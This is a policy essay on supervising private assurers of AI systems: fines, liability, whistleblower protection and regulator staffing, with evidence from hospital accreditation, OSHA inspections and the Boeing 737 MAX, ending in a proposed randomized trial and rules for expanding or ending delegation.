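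Penalties have to be larger when the regulator re-inspects fewer cases. Suppose an assurer saves $20,000 by skipping part of a test, and the regulator re-inspects 5 percent of her cases. The fine has to exceed $400,000 to make cheating unprofitable on average, or $500,000 if inspectors detect only 80 percent of such omissions in the cases they re-inspect. For smaller faults, the regulator might order retraining or make the assurer repeat the work at her own expense. The July FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would have allowed for this by having the Under Secretary write rules on when corrective action is required and when a verifier must lose its licence.

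Removing an assurer is hardest when there are few of them. After Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, large companies had four big audit firms to choose from instead of five. If an AI regulator had licensed three assurers for frontier models, removing one might leave the others without enough staff to take over its clients. Knowing this, the assurers might doubt that the regulator would ever remove one. The regulator should therefore plan for a removal before it needs one, for example by keeping copies of each assurer's files and arranging for government testers to fill the gap.

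When a regulator removes an assurer, it must decide what happens to the certificates that the assurer has issued. Under the EU's AI Act, certificates from a notified body that loses its designation can stay valid for nine months if the national authority confirms that the system poses no risk and another notified body takes responsibility for it. This protects companies that did nothing wrong, but it does not cover certificates that the body should never have issued, which can be identified only by reviewing the old cases.

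### Suing a negligent certifier

A victim who sues an assurer can punish careless work that the supervisor missed. The case of PIP, a French maker of breast implants, shows how uncertain that remedy can be. PIP filled its implants with cheap industrial silicone and hid this from TÜV Rheinland, the German firm that certified its quality system for the EU. Between 1998 and 2008, TÜV made eight visits to PIP, all announced in advance. It never inspected the business records, which might have shown what silicone the company was buying, and it never had the implants tested. A French public authority discovered the fraud in 2010.

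In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a certifier of medical devices had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records, but had to act if it saw evidence that a device might not comply. The court left damages to national law. A German patient lost her case against TÜV, while a Paris appeal court found the firm negligent in 2021. The EU now requires these certifiers to carry out unannounced audits, which would probably have protected patients better than a clearer right to sue.

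Fathom reports that nobody has settled whether the evaluator, the developer or the deployer should pay when an AI system passes an evaluation and later causes harm. Unlimited liability could drive small assurers out of the market, since damages might be thousands of times their fee. Near-immunity, as in the July FRONTIER Act, removes a reason to be careful. Lawmakers could compromise by making assurers liable for negligence up to a multiple of their fee and requiring them to insure that amount. An assurer would then owe damages for signing off without looking at the evidence, but not for missing a fault after running a sound test.

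Partnership on AI recommends requiring assurers to carry professional insurance once the market can supply it, and Brown wants policies written for AI assurers instead of general cover for professional errors. Insurers would then have their own reason to examine how an assurer works. Developers should be liable too. OpenAI's federal plan would hold them liable for severe harms without giving them blanket protection, but Khan points out that it states this as a single principle. That principle will do little to support the plan's other obligations until someone turns it into a workable legal standard.

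### People inside who know

The accusations against Delve came from customers who compared notes after an email warned them of a leak, and the person who wrote up the accusations stayed anonymous. An assurer's own staff often know more than its customers do. For example, a junior analyst may have seen her manager delete a failed test, which no sample of finished reports would show.

Partnership on AI asks bodies that oversee assurers to set up channels for complaints and whistleblowing. These channels are of limited use if people lose their jobs for using them. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the July FRONTIER Act, the earlier draft protected whistleblowers across the whole industry and barred employers from making them sign those rights away. The July bill dropped this protection but kept a confidential way for any member of the public to report an incident.

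California's SB 53 protects a developer's employees who work on catastrophic risks, but not an outside assurer's analysts. A law that relies on private assurers should also cover their employees and subcontractors. It should let them take evidence straight to the regulator despite a confidentiality agreement, and protect a developer's employee who tells an assurer where to look. The regulator still has to check the reports it receives, because a competitor or an angry former employee may make a false one. Delve's accusers say the company blames jealous competitors for the charges against it.

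### Whether the supervisor can do the job

All of these tasks require people who can tell a good test from a bad one. Brown told Fathom that an outside auditor often cannot test an AI agent as a whole in a repeatable way. Instead, the auditor tests parts of the agent and then judges whether the whole is probably safe. A supervisor can use a checklist to confirm that the auditor tested the parts, but needs skill to question the auditor's judgement about the whole.

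A regulator need not have many staff to supervise assurers of ordinary systems. If it supervises ten assurers, re-inspects 29 cases for each every year and needs two people for a week per case, it needs 580 person-weeks a year, or about 13 full-time staff. These staff should also carry out some complete audits without an assurer, so that they keep the skill of planning a test as well as criticising one. For frontier models, they would need scarcer skills and much more computing power. Khan similarly argues that the requirements in OpenAI's plan would bind developers only as far as CAISI had the people and tools to keep up with their releases.

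By that standard, a serious weakness of the July FRONTIER Act was that it barely created the office that was to carry it out. Only one sentence, in the list of definitions, sets up the post of Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, to be appointed by the Secretary of Commerce. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) lists the duties, which include writing the Act's rules, receiving incident reports, and licensing and overseeing the IVOs. Three sets of rules were due within 180 days, each after public consultation. The bill authorised no budget for the office and gave it no special power to pay technical experts more than ordinary civil servants.

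The sponsors had a fuller design to draw on in the earlier draft. According to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, that draft would have formally established CAISI in the Commerce Department under its own director, with about $100 million a year and special hiring powers. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee advanced a separate bill from Obernolte in June to put CAISI into law and authorise its funding. If Congress had passed both of his bills, CAISI would have received the funding, but a different office would have had the duty to supervise IVOs.

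The revised FRONTIER Act addresses part of this criticism. Hashim and colleagues say it would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department that would run an evaluation regime and could block dangerous models. But a regulator that can block a model needs more expertise than one that only files reports, and granting it stronger powers does not provide the staff. The criticism still applies unless Congress funds the new body, lets it pay salaries that engineers will accept, and has it working before the first IVO applies for a licence. If the rules take effect first, the Under Secretary will have to approve verifiers' methods without anyone able to test them, and the first licences will go to the applicants with the most convincing written plans.

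## Testing whether private assurance performs as well as inspection

A regulator can license private assurers, pay them fairly and re-inspect their work without learning whether they protect the public as well as its own inspectors would. Finding out requires comparing the two, and no published study has yet had private assurers and government inspectors check comparable AI systems and then measured which protected the public better.

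Brundage and colleagues favour a system, modelled on financial auditing, in which private firms do most of the audits under public oversight. They argue that governments struggle to keep enough experts, and that dividing the work stops any one institution from gaining too much power over AI. These are sensible reasons to expect private auditing to work, but an official can't use them to estimate how many violations she would miss by relying on it. The closest measurements of this come from hospitals, workplaces and aircraft.

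### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison requires private auditors and government inspectors to examine similar cases, which rarely happens if companies choose their own checker. Levine (2012), in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, gave Congress the example of a voluntary safety programme that admits only workplaces with below-average injury rates. In the example, 100 firms with average rates adopt the programme's methods, which are useless. Two years later, some of the firms have fewer injuries by luck, and only those can join. The members then look safer than their industry and safer than they used to be. A voluntary AI audit that attracts developers after a good year would look effective for the same reason.

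Assurers and inspectors also need to use the same criteria. If assurers ask whether an employer has a policy against biased hiring while inspectors test the software for bias, the number of violations each group finds is a poor measure of which is better at finding them.

Someone other than the checkers or the companies should measure the results. Levine points out that workplace inspectors often find incomplete injury records and order the company to improve them, so recorded injuries can rise after an inspection even if the workplace has become safer. In the late 1980s, OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, imposed multimillion-dollar fines on a few large plants for poor record-keeping. Reported injury rates at very large manufacturing plants then more than doubled. A strict AI assurer could likewise make a developer look worse by getting it to log incidents it used to ignore.

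Finally, a comparison has to include deterrence, meaning the violations that companies avoid because they expect a check. PSNet's *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals* (2018) summarises a study of 1,984 hospitals that the Joint Commission, a private accreditor, visited without warning. Patients admitted during the visits were less likely to die within 30 days than patients admitted in the three weeks before or after. Hospital staff were probably more careful while the surveyors were there. Private checkers can evidently change behaviour, but the improvement ended when they left, so a comparison based only on audit days would make assurers look more effective than they are.

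### Hospitals with private and public checkers

Hospitals offer the most direct comparison available because Medicare lets them choose between private accreditation and state inspection. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared 3,337 hospitals that had chosen accreditation with 1,063 that had chosen state inspection, using Medicare records of about 4.2 million admissions for 15 common medical conditions and six kinds of surgery. The study adjusted for differences between patients, including age and illnesses, and for the hospitals' size, type and location.

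| Outcome | Private accreditation | State inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, medical patients | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, surgical patients | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical patients | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgical patients | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Lam and colleagues concluded that accreditation was not associated with lower mortality. The gap in medical deaths was statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.03), but not by the stricter threshold of 0.0125 that they had set because they were testing four outcomes. If the gap is real, it amounts to about 40 fewer deaths per 10,000 patients, which is large enough to matter. The gap in medical readmissions did meet the stricter threshold.

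So private accreditors did not do clearly worse than state inspectors, but this is weak evidence that they did as well, because the two groups of hospitals were so different. About 93 percent of the state-inspected hospitals had fewer than 100 beds, compared with 34 percent of those with Joint Commission accreditation. Most of the state-inspected hospitals were rural, and only 28 percent had an intensive care unit, compared with 73 percent of the Joint Commission hospitals. Statistical adjustment can correct only for recorded differences. Lam and colleagues suspect that hospitals with more resources tend to choose accreditation, which would make accreditors look better than they are.

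The two groups also differed in how often they were inspected. According to Lam and colleagues, state agencies inspect every year, while accreditors have to visit only once every three years. Hospitals also have other reasons to keep patients alive, including malpractice suits, competition and pressure from insurers. Death rates could therefore be similar even if one group's inspectors were much better than the other's, which may explain how these results fit with the high disparity rates between accreditors and state inspectors. The study also tested accreditors that Medicare supervises, so it doesn't support leaving private assurers unsupervised.

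Pellegrini (2019), in a column published by the American College of Surgeons, argues that studies should measure the outcomes that accreditation is designed to improve. He counts 170 published analyses of accreditation or certification, of which 135 were favourable and only 4 negative. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a review, similarly found that 15 of 24 studies of patient outcomes reported a benefit and none reported overall harm. However, a study can favour accreditation without comparing it with government inspection. Several studies in the review compared hospitals that followed accreditation standards closely with hospitals that did not, which provides evidence for the standards but does not help an official decide who should check them.

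### What random inspections achieve

Research on workplace safety comes closer to an experiment, but it does not cover private assurers. From 1996 to 2006, California's safety regulator randomly selected some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that the regulator had not selected. They used data from the workers' compensation system, which avoids the problem with injury records because an inspection does not change a company's reasons for reporting. Inspection cut injuries by 9.4 percent and the cost of compensation claims by 26 percent, and the improvement seemed to last at least five years. They found no sign that inspection reduced employment or sales.

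Levine told Congress that this was "gold standard" evidence, but the Department of Labor's review rated the study's evidence as moderate. The researchers did not know the full list from which the regulator had drawn its random sample, so they had to pick the comparison firms themselves, matching them by industry, region and size. Injuries had followed similar trends in both groups before the inspections, which supports the comparison, but an unrecorded difference could still explain part of the result.

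The same researchers later studied a federal programme with a true lottery. Arnold Ventures, which funded the work, reports that the study covered 13,251 workplaces. Those that OSHA inspected had 4 percent fewer serious injuries over about four years, though this was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). Within the next three years, OSHA also inspected 24 percent of the workplaces that had lost the lottery, which probably made the two groups more alike. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) reports a larger reduction of 9 percent, or 2.4 fewer serious injuries per inspection over five years. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400.

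Unlike the extra random visits in Gujarat, these workplace inspections seem to have worked. An AI regulator should therefore compare assurers with inspectors who have real powers and use them. Assurers could easily outperform a neglected inspectorate like New York City's and still do poor work. The benefit of workplace inspection may also be larger than these figures show. Workplaces that were not inspected may have become safer because their managers feared being next, and Levine acknowledges that his method could not measure this.

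### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, lets some Boeing employees check on its behalf that aircraft designs meet its rules. This arrangement shows what can go wrong when a regulator relies on other people's findings, although these "authorized representatives" are not assurers, because they work for the company they check. Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly forced the plane's nose down.

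The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, documents four cases in which the FAA's representatives at Boeing failed to act in the FAA's interest. In 2013, one agreed to describe MCAS as part of an existing system, because Boeing feared that calling it new would mean more certification work and pilot training. Four representatives knew that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to react to MCAS in a simulator and had called the result "catastrophic", but the staff found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In 2016, another raised concerns inside Boeing about faulty sensor data and repeated MCAS activation, but did not pass them on to the FAA. Both problems later contributed to the two crashes. In the fourth case, a representative knew that Boeing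 was delivering planes with a warning that did not work.

In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the representatives who responded said they felt undue pressure. Yet the committee's staff concluded that not all of the four cases broke FAA rules. The Department of Transportation's internal watchdog, the OIG, also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. But the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

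Some of the people checking the plane had noticed the danger, but their warnings never reached the regulator. A comparison of private and public checkers should therefore score each on what it reports to the regulator. If an assurer's analyst finds a dangerous fault and her manager leaves it out of the report, the comparison should count that as a miss.

The case does not prove that the FAA would have done better alone. FAA managers had overruled the agency's engineers in Boeing's favour on another aircraft, and its offices failed to share information about MCAS. A single disaster is also too little evidence to estimate how often either kind of check fails.

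The FAA has since tried something closer to an experiment. It had stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates, the final clearance for each new plane, on the 737 MAX in 2019 and the 787 in 2022. Starting September 29, 2025, Boeing and FAA inspectors issued certificates for some of these planes in alternate weeks (FAA, 2025). The FAA (2026) reports that quality findings over eight months were comparable whether Boeing or the FAA issued the certificates. It returned the whole task to Boeing on July 20, 2026.

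Alternating weeks between Boeing and the FAA allows a fair comparison, because planes that leave the same factory a week apart are much alike. But Boeing knew which weeks were its own, the FAA's announcement gives no figures, and both sides may have missed the same faults. Funk (2026), in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*, recalls that a panel flew off a 737 MAX in January 2024. The FAA was then issuing every certificate for the model, so its inspectors had presumably cleared that plane. The test also covered only the last stage of production, while the fault in MCAS was in the design. Similarly, an AI regulator that found assurers good at checking release records would still know little about how well they judge a new model.

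### Four hundred systems

Assurers can be worse than inspectors at every check and still find far more violations. Suppose 400 hiring systems are in use and 40 of them break a rule. A regulator can inspect only 40 systems. If it picks them at random, it will inspect 4 violators on average, and inspectors who spot 90 percent of violations will find 3.6 of them.

Private assurers check all 400 and report 24 violations, 60 percent of the total. They report more than the regulator because they check everyone. The regulator would need about 267 inspections to find as many, so the comparison depends heavily on who can pay for coverage.

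Conflicts of interest can erase this advantage. Assurers who report 9 percent of violations find 3.6 violations, the same as the regulator. If they report a smaller share, they do worse than the regulator despite visiting ten times as many companies. Such a low rate is plausible, since auditors in Gujarat reported at most about one in eight violations of the particle limit when plants chose their own auditors.

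The regulator could use its 40 inspections to recheck systems that the assurers have cleared. If the assurers report 24 violations and raise no false alarms, they clear 376 systems, of which 16 break the rule. A random 40 of the cleared systems will include 1.7 violators on average, and the inspectors will spot about 1.5. That seems a poor result, since the same 40 inspections would find 3.6 violations if there were no assurers.

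Re-inspection may be valuable mainly because it changes how assurers behave when they expect it. If it leads them to report 64 percent of violations instead of 60, they report 1.6 more, which exceeds the number inspectors find directly. If it keeps them from dropping to 20 percent, they report 16 more than they otherwise would. If an assurer wrongly clears ten systems to please her clients, inspectors have a better than 60 percent chance of catching at least one, so she has good reason to be careful if she could lose her licence.

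Deterrence can also make inspection leave fewer violations than private audits do, even when it catches fewer. Each violator has a 9 percent chance of being caught under random inspection and a 60 percent chance under private audits. But if an inspector's finding costs the company $1 million in fines and an assurer's finding costs it $100,000 in repairs, the expected cost of breaking the rule is $90,000 under inspection and only $60,000 under audits. If the fines persuade 25 of the 40 violators to obey the rule and the repair costs persuade none, inspectors will find only 1 or 2 violations and leave about 14, while assurers will find 24 and leave 16. An official who counted violations found would prefer the assurers, even though inspection would leave fewer people exposed to a biased system.

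### When one violation matters most

So far every violation has counted equally. Suppose instead that 39 of the 40 violations would each cause $1 million of harm and the last would cause $1 billion. Suppose also that assurers still report 60 percent of the smaller violations but have only a 5 percent chance of reporting the largest, which is hard to find, perhaps because the company is hiding it.

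| Who checks | Chance of finding the worst violation | Average harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Assurers, all 400 systems | 5% | $73 million |
| Inspectors, 40 systems at random | 9% | $94 million |
| Inspectors, 40 systems that look most dangerous | 72% | At least $720 million |

The last row assumes that the regulator's warning signs give it an 80 percent chance of including the worst system among the 40 it inspects, and that inspectors then have a 90 percent chance of recognising the violation. If the warning signs are poor, most of the advantage disappears. The table also assumes that inspectors' legal powers let them uncover what the company hides from assurers.

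The workplace research supports putting effort into choosing where to inspect. Johnson and colleagues estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where the researchers predicted a visit would prevent the most. Choosing the workplaces with the highest expected number of injuries would have done nearly as well. But these estimates relied on records of many past injuries, which an AI regulator lacks.

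In this example, the regulator should inspect the 40 most dangerous systems itself, whatever the assurers say about them, and leave most checks on the other 360 to assurers. An average success rate across all 400 systems would not show why the work should be divided this way, so any trial should report serious and minor violations separately.

### A trial that a regulator could run

A regulator considering assurers for hiring software could run a two-year trial with two parts, one to measure detection and the other the effect on companies.

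To compare how well private assurers and government inspectors detect problems, assurers audit their clients as usual and preserve the systems and records they examined. Software picks 200 of these audits at random, and inspectors check the preserved copies against the same criteria without seeing the assurers' reports. Where the two sides disagree, a panel of outside experts decides which is right without knowing which side reached which finding. The panel should also count each side's false alarms.

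If 10 percent of systems break the rule, 200 pairs will contain only about 20 violations, and the panel will never see the ones that both sides missed. A research team with no ties to either side should therefore plant faults, ranging from obvious to well hidden, in copies of real systems and submit them through invented companies. If the two sides get different results on a fifth of the faults, the margin of error on the difference between their detection rates will be about 20 percentage points with 20 faults, about 9 with 100, and about 4 with 400.

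To measure the effect on companies, the regulator divides employers into two groups at random. Assurers check every employer in the first group, with some re-inspection. The regulator inspects the second group at its normal rate. It should tell companies which group they are in, because deterrence depends on what they expect. The penalty for a given violation should be the same in both groups, or differences in penalties could affect the results. Employers that use the same vendor's tool should be in the same group, because fixing the tool for one of them will probably fix it for all.

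At the end, a university team could send each employer pairs of fictitious applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent sex or race. Neither the employers nor the checkers would control the result. The regulator would need about 680 employers in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 10 to 15 percent in the share that break the rule, and more if many share vendors. The 400 systems in the earlier example would be too few.

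Equal results in the two groups could mean that both kinds of check work or that neither does. If the law is new, the regulator can find out which is true by adding a third group that joins the scheme two years later.

The regulator should also record how much staff time the assurers save. Since the late 1990s, makers of some lower-risk medical devices in the United States have been able to send their applications to accredited private reviewers. Government staff often repeated the reviews, which wasted much of the effort. The share of applications that used the scheme fell from 9.3 percent in 2008 to 2.4 percent in 2020. The trial should also show what inspectors do with any time they save. The FAA, for example, says its inspectors will look for problems earlier in production.

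There are only about five frontier developers, too few to compare randomly assigned groups. The regulator can still pair an audit with an inspection for every major release and plant faults in test copies of models. If each developer released four models a year, the regulator would get 20 pairs a year. Even if assurers and inspectors agreed on all 20, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as 1 in 7. The regulator should therefore expand delegation for these models slowly, and a year of agreement would not justify ending inspection.

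### Expanding, holding or ending the delegation

The regulator should publish its decision rules before the trial starts, because afterwards the assurers, their clients and a finance ministry hoping for savings will have reasons to call the trial a success. For example, it could require that the share of serious faults assurers detect be at most 10 percentage points below the inspectors' share, and that violations be at most 5 percentage points more common among companies checked by assurers than among those checked by inspectors.

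| Decision | Serious planted faults | Violations at the end of the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Expand | The gap is under 10 points, even allowing for the margin of error | The increase is under 5 points, even allowing for the margin of error |
| Hold | The margin of error includes 10 points | The margin of error includes 5 points |
| End | The gap is over 10 points, even allowing for the margin of error | The increase is over 5 points, even allowing for the margin of error |

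The assurers should have to pass both tests before the regulator expands the delegation, and failing either should be enough to end it. If they score 2 points below the inspectors on 100 faults, the true gap could be as large as 11 points, so the regulator leaves the delegation as it is. The same score on 400 faults would rule out a gap of more than about 6 points, and the assurers would pass the first test. For minor faults, the regulator can accept a wider gap, because assurers who check everyone can miss more per visit and still leave fewer violations behind than the inspectors do.

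If the trial's results are unclear, the regulator could extend it once, for a year, with more planted faults. If the results are still unclear after that, the delegation should lapse so that the regulator can't keep putting off a decision. The delegation should also lapse by law at the end of the two years unless the regulator renews it.

The regulator should suspend an assurer at once for acts such as forging evidence, hiding a serious finding or refusing to hand over files for re-inspection. If several assurers do the same thing, the fault probably lies in the scheme, and the regulator should suspend the whole delegation while it investigates.

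A regulator can end a delegation only if it still has people to do the work. The FAA could take over issuing Boeing's airworthiness certificates because it had its own inspectors. An AI regulator that cut its inspectors during the trial would have to keep using the private assurers even if they failed. The regulator should keep enough staff to resume the most important inspections within weeks, and pay for them out of the savings from delegation. If it later tries delegation again, it can do as the FAA did and hand back part of the work first, while its own inspectors do the rest.
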